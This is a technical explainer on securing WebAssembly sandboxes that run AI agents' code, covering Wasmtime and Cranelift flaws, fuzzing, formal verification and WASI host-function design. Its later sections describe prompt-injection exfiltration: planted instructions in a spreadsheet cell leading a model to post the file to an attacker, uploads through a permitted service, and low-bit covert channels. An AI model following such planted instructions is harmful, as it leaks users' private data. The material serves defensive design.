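Cranelift had a better security record than Winch in April. Of the eleven flaws the team found in its search, four were in Winch and two in Cranelift, and neither critical flaw affected Cranelift on x86-64. Winch is newer, and the team scrutinises Cranelift on x86-64 the most because it thinks most production systems have historically used that combination.

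### Numbers too large for their space

The Bytecode Alliance published two more escapes on 19 October 2026, and one of them affects Cranelift on every kind of processor. Both have a score of 9.9. (The April scores come from a newer version of the scoring system, so 9.0 and 9.9 are not directly comparable.)

CVE-2026-115889, the one that affects every processor, involves the numbers Cranelift assigns to intermediate values, each stored in a fixed amount of space. According to the public record, reproduced in OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026), a function with enough values could make the number overflow silently, as a three-digit counter goes from 999 to 000. Later instructions then referred to the wrong value, possibly one of a different type. An attacker who could control this error might break out of the sandbox.

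Wasmtime 43.0.0, which was out by early April, and all later versions are free of the flaw. The 36 line, which the project supports for two years, stayed vulnerable until October. Perhaps a change in 43.0.0 removed the flaw before anyone recognised it as a sandbox escape. If so, operators who chose the long-term version for its stability were worse off for six months than those who took the newest one.

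CVE-2026-115893 affects only ARM64. In code of unusual size, Cranelift could give a conditional branch the wrong destination, which OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115893* (2026) says lets a guest jump to arbitrary positions in the code. Guard regions are a weak defence against such errors because the jump may skip the instructions that would have kept the guest's next memory access in bounds.

ARM64 hosts that had installed the April fixes were still vulnerable (The Hacker News, *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes*, 2026). In late October, only Wasmtime's 36, 48, 49 and 50 release lines were still receiving security fixes. Support for the 24 line had ended on 20 August, and most versions get only two months of support, so a host on version 45, for example, had to move to a different line. The maintainers had reported no attacks, and as of 26 October neither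 flaw was in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

Another Cranelift flaw, RUSTSEC-2026-0637, followed on 4 December. A jump instruction usually contains the distance to its destination, in a field that holds a limited range of numbers. Various jump distances could overflow at the extreme ends of that range, according to OffSeq's *wasmtime · Cranelift* (2026), which lists a score of 9.8. A jump with the wrong distance lands in the wrong place, so it is reasonable to fear an escape. But the score is weak evidence of one, because it is calculated for damage that stays under a single security authority. The October scores are calculated for damage that crosses from one authority to another, as it does when a program escapes a sandbox.

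| Flaw | Cause | Processors | Default settings affected? | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 Cranelift escape | 32-bit position reloaded as a signed number | x86-64 | Yes | Cranelift 0.73.1, 0.74 |
| RUSTSEC-2023-0090 | Multiplication in 64 bits instead of 32 | x86-64 | Yes | Wasmtime 4.0.1, 5.0.1, 6.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-34971 | Address checked and address used could differ | ARM64 | No, only without Spectre defences | 36.0.7, 42.0.2, 43.0.1 |
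| CVE-2026-34987 | Upper half of a register not always zero | ARM64; x86-64 in theory | No, only with Winch | 36.0.7, 42.0.2, 43.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-115889 | Overflow in the numbering of values | All | Yes | 36.0.19, 43.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-115893 | Wrong destination for a branch | ARM64 | Yes | 36.0.19, 48.0.7, 49.0.4 |
| RUSTSEC-2026-0637 | Overflow in jump distances | OffSeq names none | Cranelift is the default; OffSeq lists no conditions | 36.0.24, 48.0.11, 50.0.4, 51.0.1 |

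Cranelift's home page still lists two miscompilations that could have let a program escape the sandbox since development began in 2016. The April and October flaws bring the total to at least five, three of them from 2026. The increase could mean that the compiler has become worse or that people have become better at finding its errors. At least the April flaws turned up in a deliberate search. Either way, a host on the 36 line needed urgent updates in April, in October and again less than seven weeks later.

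### V8 compiles the busiest code twice

Pyodide on a server runs in V8, the JavaScript engine that Google develops for Chrome, rather than in Wasmtime, because Node.js and Deno both use V8 to run WebAssembly. V8 first compiles a function with a fast baseline compiler, whose aims are similar to Winch's. If the guest calls the function often, V8 recompiles it with an optimising compiler, TurboFan, while the guest is running, and then switches to the new version.

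A Wasmtime host picks one compiler and can finish compiling before any guest starts. V8 uses two compilers, an error in either can matter, and both are likely to compile a Python interpreter's core functions. The guest's behavior also influences which functions V8 recompiles and when, so an operator can't test one fixed piece of machine code and keep using it. V8's optimizing compiler, TurboFan, may produce code only slightly faster than that of Wasmtime's Cranelift. Cranelift's home page cites a comparison in which its code ran about 2% slower than TurboFan's.

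V8 has an internal barrier, called the V8 sandbox, that is meant to contain the damage if a compiler error lets someone corrupt memory. V8 reserves one large region of address space for JavaScript objects and linear memories, and stores references within it as offsets from the region's start, so a corrupted reference still points inside the region. To refer to anything outside, V8 uses an index into a protected table, much as WebAssembly does for indirect calls. An attacker who has corrupted an object should therefore need a second flaw to reach the rest of the process.

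On a Pyodide server this helps less than in a browser. The JavaScript objects of the host's own script are in the same region as the guest's memory, so an attacker may be able to change what the script does without leaving the region. The barrier is also a V8 build option, so an operator has to check whether the Node.js or Deno in use includes it. Chrome also runs V8 in a process with very few operating-system permissions. Node.js has no comparable restriction by default, so an attacker who escapes from V8 gets whatever access the operating system gives to the server process.

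### Who controls the module

To exploit the October flaws, an attacker must get a vulnerable copy of Wasmtime to compile a module the attacker controls. The Hacker News therefore considers the risk highest for services that compile other people's modules, and gives Fastly's platform for customer code as an example. The rest of this assessment, which applies the same condition to AI agents, is inferred from how the flaws work.

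A service that lets a model or a user submit finished modules is in the same position as Fastly and has to install compiler fixes within days. It should also assume that a guest will occasionally escape the sandbox, which justifies the overhead of putting a separate process or virtual machine around the runtime.

Systems such as TOOLPRO are somewhat less exposed, because an attacker can influence the module only through TOOLPRO's translation. A limit on program size might have blocked the October flaws, since one needs a function with a very large number of values and the other needs unusually large code. But it would not have stopped the 2023 flaw, which a few instructions could trigger.

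Packages can turn a Python-only service into one that compiles strangers' modules. Many Python libraries have native extensions, which in WebAssembly are compiled modules too. If the model's code may install any package from a public index, anyone who can publish a package can supply a module, and a planted instruction can cause the model to install it. An operator who offers a fixed set of libraries, built and tested in advance, controls what the compiler receives.

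Pyodide can lose the advantage of a fixed interpreter, because JavaScript in V8 can compile new WebAssembly modules. Unless the operator blocks Python's access to the JavaScript functions that do this, anyone who can run Python code can reach V8's compiler flaws.

The least exposed design is a fixed interpreter in Wasmtime that accepts only Python source and cannot load further modules. Users then cannot produce the oversized code behind the October flaws. The interpreter's own machine code might still contain a compiler error, because ordinary C programs also have large functions and multiply array indexes. To exploit that error, hostile Python would have to make the interpreter run the miscompiled operation on a number that correct C code would never supply. Ordinary Python doesn't allow this, because the interpreter checks a list index before using it, but a memory-corruption bug in the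 interpreter or one of its C libraries might. An attacker would therefore usually need both a flaw in the guest and a compiler flaw affecting code that the guest flaw can reach.

An operator can make this harder still by leaving out `ctypes`, a standard Python module that gives code direct access to memory. With `ctypes`, an attacker may not need the first flaw. If the host keeps compiled code on disk, updating Wasmtime does not fix that code, which keeps the old version's errors until the operator recompiles the interpreter.

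## How WebAssembly compilers are tested and verified

A dangerous compiler error can go unnoticed for years because ordinary programs rarely contain the unusual values or very large functions that trigger it. Wasmtime's developers look for such errors by running large numbers of generated programs, by proving parts of the compiler correct and, since the spring of 2026, by having language models search the source code.

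### Fuzzing

A fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs and feeds them to the software under test. The simplest kind detects only crashes, so it catches few miscompilations, because a miscompiled program may run normally and return the wrong number. A compiler's fuzzer can instead generate a valid module, run it in two ways, for example through Cranelift and in a simple interpreter, and check whether the results differ, which would mean that at least one is wrong.

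Wasmtime requires continuous fuzzing for features in tier 1, its highest level of support, and relies on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service for open-source projects. In its April 2026 report, the Bytecode Alliance acknowledged that neither the Cranelift nor the Winch compiler had continuous fuzzing on ARM64, because OSS-Fuzz has no ARM64 machines. Developers ran the fuzzers on ARM64 only occasionally, while working on related code. The team does not know whether continuous fuzzing would have caught the ARM64 errors it disclosed that month.

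The other gap was in testing how strings pass between parts of a WebAssembly program. A fuzzer checked that valid strings arrived correctly, but none checked that Wasmtime handled invalid ones safely. Three of the April flaws were in this code, and the team thinks a fuzzer for invalid strings could have found each of them. The team has generally found it much harder to test that invalid programs trap than that valid ones work, probably because the fuzzer has to determine exactly which check should fail.

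Fuzzing also tests only a sample of the possible inputs. An operation on two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. The fuzzer RGFuzz improves the odds of finding bugs by using Cranelift's own translation rules to guide what it generates. It has found bugs that way, according to McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics*.

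### Proving a rule correct

Formal verification can cover all 2^64 inputs at once, at least for a small piece of the compiler. Cranelift's instruction selection suits this approach because its developers write it as a long list of separate rules, in a small language called ISLE. Each rule has a pattern to look for in the intermediate form and a replacement that is closer to machine code. VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight, Modular Verification for WebAssembly-to-Native Instruction Selection*, describe a verifier called Crocus and give this example of a simple but faulty rule:

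```
(rule
  (lower (rotr x y))
  (a64_rotr I64 x y))
```

The second line is the pattern, a request to rotate the bits of x right by y places. Bits that drop off the right end come back on the left. The third line is the replacement, ARM64's 64-bit rotate instruction.

Suppose x is the 8-bit number 00000001 and y is 1. The correct result is 10000000, or 128. Cranelift keeps an 8-bit number in the lowest eight bits of a 64-bit register and ignores the rest. The 64-bit instruction moves the 1 from the register's lowest bit to its highest, 56 places above where it should be. The lowest eight bits are now all zero, so the program gets 0 instead of 128.

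Crocus looks for such cases with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. Here the formula is satisfied by any x and y for which the pattern and the replacement give different results. If the solver finds such a pair, the developer gets a counterexample like the one above. If it proves that none exists, the rule is correct for every input. Crocus repeats the check for each number width, and this rule would pass at 64 bits but fail at 8, 16 and 32. For 8- and 16-bit numbers, Cranelift has a separate rule that fills the bits above the number with zeros and then builds the rotation out of shifts.

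Someone must also define each term, such as `rotr`, for the solver. After VanHattum and colleagues added 13 definitions for x86-64, Crocus took less than a second to find the error behind the 2023 sandbox escape, which was already public. It also found two new errors, neither of which endangered a sandbox in practice. Crocus verified only 19.8% of the rules that Cranelift used to compile WebAssembly's standard test suite.

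McLoughlin and colleagues built a successor, Arrival, which covers far more. A translation often applies ten or more rules in a row, and Arrival can check the combined result without a definition for every step in between. Unrestricted, the ARM64 rules would combine in more than 487 million ways, so developers choose a few points at which to split these sequences. Arrival takes most of its definitions of machine instructions from Arm's own machine-readable specification. It also handles loads and stores, by checking that the machine code accesses the address and number of bytes that the intermediate form requires. A wrong address caused both the 2023 escape and the April 2026 flaw in Cranelift.

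Arrival proved 10,807 cases correct. Each case is one path through the rules for one width of number. Proofs for another 27 cases, mainly divisions and remainders, had not finished after four hours each.

It also found an error in a translation that Crocus had passed. An 8-bit signed number ranges from −128 to 127, so the result of dividing −128 by −1 does not fit, and the program should trap. The machine code checked for −128 by subtracting 1 and looking for an overflow, but it subtracted in 32 bits, where −129 is valid, so the trap never happened. Crocus could not represent traps, and its hand-written definition of this step did not reflect the faulty behaviour. A sound proof can miss a real bug if it relies on a wrong definition. This error did not put WebAssembly's sandbox at risk, because WebAssembly has no 8-bit division.

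### What the proofs leave out

Arrival covers one stage of compilation for one family of processors. Wasmtime adds bounds checks earlier, when it translates a module into Cranelift's intermediate form, so a check could be missing even if every verified rule were correct. Arrival also doesn't check the later steps, in which Cranelift assigns registers and fills in jump destinations. The proof excludes vector instructions and branches, and the ARM64 escape disclosed in October was in a branch. *Control flow specs in Arrival* (Stanisic, 2026) pointed out in May that Arrival had no definitions for jumps, conditional branches or calls.

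Only two of the seven serious compiler flaws described earlier came from Cranelift's instruction selection. One was the 2023 escape on x86-64, an architecture that Arrival's proofs do not cover, partly because Intel had not published a specification like Arm's when the researchers did their work.

The other was April's ARM64 flaw, which Arrival should have caught. The faulty rule first appeared in Wasmtime 32.0.0, but the formal model still described the older rules. When the team updated the model, the verifier flagged the same error that the language models had found. Wasmtime releases a version every month, so the error had probably been there for about a year. The obstacle is the work of keeping the definitions up to date with the compiler, since a nearly complete run takes only ten minutes on a desktop computer.

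Some other compilers have stronger proofs. McLoughlin and colleagues cite vWasm, a WebAssembly compiler for x86-64 with a complete proof that its output stays inside the sandbox, which is the property that matters most to a host. vWasm has no proof that compiled programs give the right answers, and the code it produces is slower than code from production compilers.

People often claim more than this for WebAssembly. The Bytecode Alliance's own April report lists Cranelift's code generator as "formally verified". The developers are more careful on Cranelift's home page, where they describe working with academics to verify "parts of the compiler".

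*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes that AI agents in finance should have to prove that each trade obeys the rules, and it relies on WebAssembly to contain the agent's code if someone defeats that check. It calls WebAssembly a "mathematically secure sandbox", citing a post on the programming blog site dev.to, and describes control-flow hijacking as "mathematically impossible". The WebAssembly standard's soundness theorems support something like this for the language as specified, but they do not apply to the machine code that actually runs. October's ARM64 flaw let a guest program jump to places in the code that it should never have reached.

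### The search with language models

In March and April 2026, Wasmtime developers from Mozilla, Akamai, F5 and the University of California San Diego (UCSD) spent three weeks using language models to search for flaws. Shun Kashiwa of UCSD built a system of several AI agents that looked for errors in each compiler and on different processors. The system then had to reproduce each suspected flaw with a working demonstration, because language models often report bugs that are not real and checking every report by hand would take up the maintainers' time. Experts also guided the search. For example, Chris Fallin wrote prompts about the compilers, and Bobby Holley contributed techniques from a similar effort on Firefox.

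The search found 11 security flaws, of which two were critical, seven moderate and two low. Discoveries slowed after the first week, and there were none in the third. A user had found a twelfth flaw in ordinary use. Together, these flaws gave the April release three times as many advisories as all of 2025 and doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history.

The team then committed itself to two changes. It would require a search of this kind before any new feature enters tier 1, and it would speed up the work of adding formal verification to Wasmtime's repository, so that every change to Cranelift's instruction-selection rules gets an automatic check. It also said that it would look into three others, without promising them:

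- continuous scanning of the code with language models
- continuous fuzzing on ARM64
- fuzzers that check whether invalid programs trap

It is unclear how much of this has happened. When Jang (2026), in *The new rule verifier*, asked about the verification work in January, Alexa VanHattum replied that the researchers were working on moving Arrival into Wasmtime's repository that spring. In late May, Stanisic was still working from Arrival's separate repository. The project does not appear to have announced since then that either the automatic verification or the continuous scanning is running.

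### How many flaws were left

The team found flaws for two weeks and none in the third. It may have found nearly all of them, or only those that these models could find with these prompts. The flaws disclosed since then help to decide which.

The stack.watch page *Bytecodealliance Bytecodealliance* lists 65 CVE records (entries in the public catalogue of security flaws) for all the Bytecode Alliance's software in 2026 by mid-November, up from between five and eight a year from 2021 to 2025. Of the 65, 46 are Wasmtime flaws dated from 14 May to 13 November.

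The summer was busier than the dates of the CVE records suggest. The sprint at first seemed to have worked, because only four of the 46 records date from before October. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime_jll* rates one of the four high, two medium and one low. The other 42 appeared within six weeks, but some records came out long after the fix. Two of October's records list fixes for the Wasmtime 24 release line, whose support had ended in August. Wiz's *RUSTSEC-2026-0223* also shows a Wasmtime advisory from 31 July, a date for which stack.watch lists none.

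Where the flaws were is more informative than when they appeared:

| Part of Wasmtime | Found in the sprint | CVE records, May to November |
|---|---|---|
| Compilers and the code they generate | 6 | 4 |
| WASI host functions | 0 | 20 |
| Rest of the runtime | 5 | 22 |

The sprint concentrated on the compilers and the riskiest parts of the runtime. The 20 flaws in WASI are therefore little evidence of how thorough it was and show only that it left a large area for later. Half of the 46 flaws affect only version 46 or later, and those versions were all released after the sprint. Some of these flaws are probably errors in new code, though an advisory may also list a flaw only from the version that first supported the affected feature.

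The evidence that the sprint found nearly all the compiler flaws is stronger than the totals suggest. Two of the four later flaws affect only version 47 onwards. A third, the overflow in the numbering of values, was already gone from the newest version in April. The fourth, October's ARM64 branch error, was present during the sprint, but the search missed it. The jump-distance flaw disclosed in December was probably present too, since it affects the version 36 line, which dates from 2025.

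The search also missed a serious flaw elsewhere in the runtime. According to stack.watch, versions from 39.0.0 onwards let a malicious guest write about 16 KB to the native stack, where it could overwrite return addresses and perhaps escape the sandbox. Few errors may have been left in the compilers, but at least one of them was critical. An unproductive third week was therefore weak evidence of safety, and another would be too.

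More than half of the 46 flaws let a guest crash the host or exhaust its resources, but not access anyone's data. These flaws are still a problem for a service that runs many users' code in one process. The sources do not show how many of the later flaws people found with AI tools. More searching, new features and late CVE records all probably contributed to the increase.

### Keeping up with the fixes

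Finding flaws protects only the hosts that install the fixes. Most Wasmtime versions are supported for only two months, so an operator who follows the monthly releases has to keep upgrading. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-02-24* (Crichton, 2026) announced the February security release, which included fixes for versions 40 and 41. The April release, six weeks later, had no fixes for either version, so anyone still using them had to switch to another release line to fix two critical flaws.

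Every twelfth version starts a long-term support line. Staying on that line avoids these moves, but the operator still has to apply patches. Between 9 April and early December, the 36 line went from 36.0.7 to 36.0.24, about one release every two weeks. Each release may require the operator to recompile stored modules, test the application and restart it.

Long-term support releases also lack some fixes. Wasmtime's policy is to copy only security fixes to older release lines, and the team fixed the many minor bugs from the sprint only in the newest code. A bug that nobody recognises as a security flaw therefore stays in the older lines. This may have happened with the overflow in the numbering of values.

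Operators who get Wasmtime through a Linux distribution may wait longer for security fixes. In September 2026, *TEMP-0000000-DA2DA0*, an entry in Debian's security tracker, listed all of Debian's Wasmtime packages as vulnerable to a published advisory. The package in trixie, Debian's stable release, was version 26.0.1, which the Wasmtime project had long since stopped supporting.

Advance warning of security releases is also getting shorter. The Wasmtime project used to announce them about three days ahead, without giving details. In May, Schneidereit (2026) asked in *Should we rethink our disclosure policy?* whether this practice still served users. The maintainer Alex Crichton was tempted to drop the notices because he thought anyone who saw one could have a language model find the flaw immediately. The maintainers discussed a private list for companies that use Wasmtime in production.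 Crichton's next notice, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*, went out one day before the release.

If the sandbox always runs the same Python interpreter, compiler fixes are less urgent. WASI fixes remain urgent because ordinary Python code can try to open, rename or link a file, and the interpreter calls a host function each time.

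## WASI and host functions: what the code is allowed to reach

A module with no imports can only compute. According to WASI.dev, the standard's website, a guest starts with no ambient authority, meaning none of the permissions a program normally inherits from whoever started it.

Such a guest can still do useful work if the host moves the data. For example, the host can copy the text of a spreadsheet into linear memory, call an exported function and copy the answer out. But Python programs rely on files, and the interpreter normally loads its standard library from files when it starts. Most hosts that run Python therefore supply at least part of WASI.

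### Opening one file

A capability is a specific permission that the host hands to the guest. For files, the usual capability in WASI is a preopened directory, which the host opens before the guest starts. Docs.rs' *agent-sandbox 0.4.0* contains the source code of a sandbox for AI agents built on Wasmtime, which grants its working directory in one line:

```rust
builder.preopened_dir(&work_dir, "/work", dir, file)?;
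```

The first argument is the real directory, such as `/srv/jobs/812`, and the second is the name the guest sees. The last two set the permissions. `dir` covers operations on the directory itself, such as creating, renaming or deleting entries, and `file` covers reading and writing the files inside.

Suppose the directory holds `sales.csv` and the model's code opens `/work/sales.csv`:

1. The C library inside the guest compares the path with the names of the preopened directories. `/work` matches, so the library turns the request into a handle (a small number that stands for the directory) and the relative path `sales.csv`. If the code had asked for `/etc/passwd`, nothing would have matched and Python would have reported an error.
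2. The guest calls WASI's function for opening files. It passes the handle, the position and length of the path in linear memory, and flags that say whether it wants to read, write, create or empty the file.
3. The runtime checks that the path lies inside linear memory, copies it and looks up the handle in a table that it keeps for this guest. Hostile code can skip step 1 and pass any handle and any path, so the host's protection starts here.
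4. The runtime compares the flags with the permissions on the directory and its files.
5. It resolves the path and rejects any that leaves the directory. A path can leave by starting at the root of the disk, by using `..` to climb upwards, or through a symbolic link, a small file that contains another path. Recent Linux kernels can enforce this rule themselves if the runtime asks. On other systems the runtime has to follow the path one part at a time.
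6. The kernel opens the file, and the runtime gives the guest a new handle for reading it.

In step 6 the kernel applies the permissions of the host process, because it has no record of the guest. If that process can read every customer's files, only the runtime's checks stop the guest from doing the same.

Every host function that accepts data has to repeat the memory check in step 3. In agent-sandbox, the developer wrote this check by hand for the functions that aren't part of WASI. The code rejects negative numbers, adds the length to the position without letting the sum overflow, and compares the result with the size of the memory. If a guest with 1 MiB of memory (1,048,576 bytes) passes position 1,048,000 and length 1,000, the data would end at 1,049,000, so the call fails. Forgetting the check would usually crash a host written in Rust and could expose the memory of a host written in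 C.

### Where WASI stands

Three versions of WASI are in use. Plain modules use version 0.1. According to WASI.dev, more runtimes support it than the later versions. Components use version 0.2, released in January 2024, or version 0.3.

A component is one or more modules wrapped in a description of their functions, with richer types than core WebAssembly has. A function in a plain module can't accept a string, only numbers that give its location in memory. A component can declare that a function takes a string, and the runtime copies it. Components written in different languages can then call one another without sharing memory. The Component Model defines the rules for this. *The Road to Component Model 1.0* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) describes it as a specification layered on top of core WebAssembly.

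In *JS･WasmにもあるRustのアレ*, a talk at a JavaScript conference in Japan in November, Yamamoto (2026) compiled a small Python function into a component and called it from Node.js. Yamamoto noted that the Component Model was still in phase 1, an early stage of standardisation, though developers can already use it through tools such as componentize-py.

WASI 0.3.0 came out on 11 June 2026. WASI.dev's *WASI 0.3* explains that its main purpose is to let components wait for slow operations together. In version 0.2, if component A called component B and B was waiting for the host, B could not pass on the host's signal that the data had arrived. In version 0.3, the runtime schedules all the components. According to Bytecode Alliance's *WASI 0.3*, programs compiled for the new version will keep working, and Wasmtime 46 is the first release to enable it by default. Wasmtime's web-server command still runs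 components built for 0.2.

The changes to networking matter more for a sandbox. In version 0.2, the guest needed an object representing network access before it could use a socket. Version 0.3 removes the object and grants access through the component's world, the list of functions that the component imports and exports. The world for command-line programs includes files, environment variables and sockets. The world for web services includes a client for outgoing requests, so a component that only needs to answer requests may also get a function for sending them. The host still decides what that function does and can make it reject every call, but the host has to use its own settings to restrict which addresses the component can reach.

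Half of the Wasmtime flaws disclosed after the spring search affect only Wasmtime 46 or later, and WASI 0.3 may explain some of the flaws. Using an older version of WASI gives only partial protection, because the versions share some file-handling code.

### When the file checks fail

Wasmtime's file functions had at least three notable flaws in 2026. In each case, the guest called a function it was allowed to call and the host checked the request badly, so the flaw did not depend on a compiler bug.

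GitLab's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026), an advisory from 5 June, describes a flaw in how Wasmtime handles directories where the guest may change entries but only read the files. Wasmtime did not check for write permission when a guest asked to open a file and empty it, so the guest could erase the contents of a file it was only supposed to read. The flaw affected applications that load Wasmtime as a library and rely on its read-only setting. Wasmtime's command-line program was unaffected in practice because it always grants full permissions on files.

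The second advisory was published on 24 June, according to OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0188* (2026). It involved hard links, which are additional names for an existing file. Suppose the host grants one directory where the customer's original files are read-only and another where result files are writable. A guest could give an original a second name in the results directory and overwrite it through that name. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-58494* (2026), Wasmtime checked the permissions on both directories but not whether the permissions on their files matched. Renaming a file had the same problem, and guests could exploit the flaw through all three versions of WASI. Its severity score is 6.5, with no impact on confidentiality but a high impact on data integrity. The fixed versions are 24.0.11, 36.0.12, 45.0.3 and 46.0.1.

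The read-only directories in agent-sandbox don't meet the conditions for the first flaw, because the program makes both the directory and its files read-only. They were probably safe from the second as well, since Wasmtime did check the directory's permissions. Operators who want a read-only directory should set both the directory and file permissions to read-only.

The third flaw was more serious because it bypassed the directory limit itself. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) rates it 8.8 and lists fixes in versions 24.0.13, 36.0.14, 46.0.3 and 47.0.4. This advisory still applied to all of Debian's Wasmtime packages in September. The rating assumes that an attack would do high damage to both secrecy and integrity outside the sandbox, but also that it requires certain conditions on the host and a user who unknowingly helps.

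A similar flaw in the Go programming language suggests why one character can matter. Go's `os.Root`, like a preopened directory, is meant to confine a program to one part of the disk. Chainguard's *CVE-2026-39822* explains that if the last part of a path was a symbolic link and the path ended in a slash, Go followed the link even when it led outside. A trailing slash tells the operating system that the name should be a directory, so the system has to follow the link to check. If `reports` is a link, a check that treats `reports` and `reports/` as the same name can therefore approve a path that the kernel then follows out of the permitted directory.

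GitLab's *CVE-2024-38358* (2024) describes a flaw in Wasmer, another runtime, that let guests follow a symbolic link out of the directory if they asked to create and write a file. On Windows, names such as `COM1` refer to devices instead of files. Wasmtime blocked these names but, according to Julia's *Wasmtime doesn't fully sandbox all the Windows device filenames*, missed versions written with a superscript digit, such as `COM¹`. Through those names, any guest with access to a directory could reach printers, modems and other attached devices.

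Stronger isolation doesn't solve the problem if the guest still works on the host's files. Docker Sandboxes run agents in microVMs. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) reports two flaws in them that could expose host files or local sockets outside the shared folder. Docker fixed both in version 0.42.0, and nobody had reported an attack.

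The host can limit the damage from the next flaw of this kind in a few ways. It can give each job a new directory with copies of the files it needs and no symbolic links, so the customer's original survives even if the guest overwrites the copy. It can run the sandbox under an operating-system account that has access to little else, so the kernel's check in step 6 becomes useful. Or it can keep the files in memory and grant no real directory.

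### Strings that pass between components

Under the Component Model, the runtime copies strings, so developers no longer write their own code to do it. This moves some of the risk from developers' code to the runtime, because every host now depends on the runtime's implementation.

Copying strings between components is complicated because programming languages store text differently. A component can use UTF-8, UTF-16, or a mixed format that uses one byte per character if the whole string allows it and UTF-16 if not. When two components use different encodings, the runtime has to convert the string as it copies. Lengths are a source of mistakes. A UTF-16 string of 1,000 units takes up 2,000 bytes, so a check that treated units as bytes would let the runtime read twice as far as it should.

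Three of the flaws that the Bytecode Alliance disclosed in April 2026 were in this code:

| Flaw | What could happen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34941 | The runtime reads past the end of the memory while converting UTF-16 to the mixed format | 6.9 |
| CVE-2026-35195 | The runtime writes outside the memory, or crashes | 6.1 |
| CVE-2026-34942 | A UTF-16 string at a misaligned position crashes the host | 5.9 |

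A fourth flaw, in the code that reads a set of yes-or-no options from a component, could also crash the host. According to OSV's *JLSEC-2026-1354* (2026), no setting protects against the first flaw, so hosts had to update.

The conversion flaws don't affect a host that runs a Python interpreter as a plain module with WASI 0.1, because it never uses the conversion code. The Component Model is more useful to a service that combines parts from several authors, who may not trust one another. In such a service, a malicious part could pass an invalid string.

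### Functions written for agents

WASI covers what an operating system normally provides. An agent's code may also need a web page, a database or another company's service, and the application's developer usually supplies these through host functions. These functions get far less scrutiny than Wasmtime, though they run outside the sandbox with the application's permissions. On a Pyodide server, Python's access to JavaScript can give the code other ways to reach the host.

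The fetch function in agent-sandbox is a typical host function. The guest supplies a web address, a method (such as GET to read or POST to send), headers and a body. The host makes the request and returns the response. Fetch is off until the operator sets a policy for it. This is a sensible default, because under a permissive policy the guest could send any data to any address.

Suppose the sales figures are in several currencies and the user wants totals in euros. The developer enables fetch so the model's code can look up exchange rates. One cell of the spreadsheet contains planted instructions, and the model follows them. Its program reads `sales.csv`, calculates the totals and also posts the whole file to an attacker's server. The user sees correct totals, and the program has used only a file and a function it was allowed to use.

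The developer can first restrict fetch to the exchange-rate service. The host has to apply this rule again whenever a site redirects the request to another address. It should also reject addresses inside the operator's network, because the request comes from the host and might otherwise reach internal systems that outsiders cannot.

A permitted destination can still receive stolen data. If customers of the rate service can store files there, the program can upload the spreadsheet to the attacker's account by putting the attacker's access key in a header. The attack on Claude Cowork used a permitted destination in this way. The host should discard any key that the guest supplies and add its own after checking the request. That key should permit only what the task needs, such as reading rates. The guest should have no access to the key, including through its files or environment variables.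 In agent-sandbox, guest code can read any environment variable that the operator configures for it.

Narrowing the arguments helps most. Instead of `fetch`, the developer can offer `get_rate(currency, date)` and have the host build the web address. The program can then choose only a currency and a date, but even these can carry information. With 150 currencies and ten years of dates, there are 547,500 possible requests, so each request can encode about 19 bits. Twenty calls could leak a short password. The attacker would need access to the rate service's records to read it, so the risk is minor for most applications. The host can remove the risk by downloading the full table before the program starts.

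| What the host offers | What the guest chooses | What hostile code can still send out |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch to any address | Address, method, headers and body | The whole spreadsheet, to anyone |
| Fetch to the rate service only | Path, method, headers and body | The whole spreadsheet, if the service lets the attacker collect it |
| The same, with the host's own key | Path, method and body | Whatever that key and the service's public pages allow |
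| `get_rate(currency, date)` | A currency and a date | About 19 bits per call, to the rate service |
| A table of rates, loaded in advance | Nothing | Nothing by this route |

A host function that accepts any SQL query gives the guest everything the application's database account can read or change, so it is safer to offer a narrow function such as `sales_by_product(quarter)`, which returns one report. The host should take the customer's identity from the logged-in session, because a guest that can supply a customer number can supply somebody else's. Using a database account with read-only access to just the necessary tables limits the damage if the function has a bug. Any function that contacts another system also needs its own time limit, because a limit on the guest's instructions doesn't count time spent waiting in the host.

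Data can also leave the sandbox in the text that the guest prints. This text goes back to the model, which may have a web search or email tool outside the sandbox. A hostile program can print private data with instructions to search the web for it, and the sandbox's network rules don't restrict what the model does next.

### Why stronger isolation does not help

If the user asks the agent to email the totals to the company's accountant, the program calls `send_email` with an address and a file. A hijacked program makes the same call with a different address. Both calls pass every check on memory, types and permissions, because nothing in the call indicates which address the user wanted. Neither a fully verified compiler nor a virtual machine would block the hijacked program's email.

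A developer can add protection by choosing which permissions a guest has at the same time. In the currency example, one guest with network access but no private files could fetch and save the exchange rates. A second guest with no network access could then read the rates and the spreadsheet. Hostile instructions in the spreadsheet would affect only the second guest, which couldn't send the data anywhere.

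This separation is impossible when the task is to send private data somewhere. The application then has to get the right recipient from a more reliable source than the guest, such as a contact list the user set up earlier. It can also ask the user to confirm the address. People tend to approve such requests out of habit, so asking works best when it is rare and the request shows exactly what will be sent and to whom.

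### One function for every outside call

TOOLPRO, which runs a model's combined web-service calls as one WebAssembly program, gives that program a single host function, `CALL`. According to *Beyond Static Endpoints*, the function takes the name of an operation the service offers, its arguments, and a READ or WRITE label. The server compares the label with its own record of whether the operation changes anything.

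Passing everything through one function also makes it safer to retry a program that fails halfway. Suppose a program has to change ten notes but crashes after the sixth. The server has logged the six completed changes. It repairs the program and restarts it, and when the program repeats the first six calls, the server returns the logged results instead of making the changes again. If the repaired program alters the arguments or order of those six calls, the server stops using the log and runs the calls normally, one at a time.

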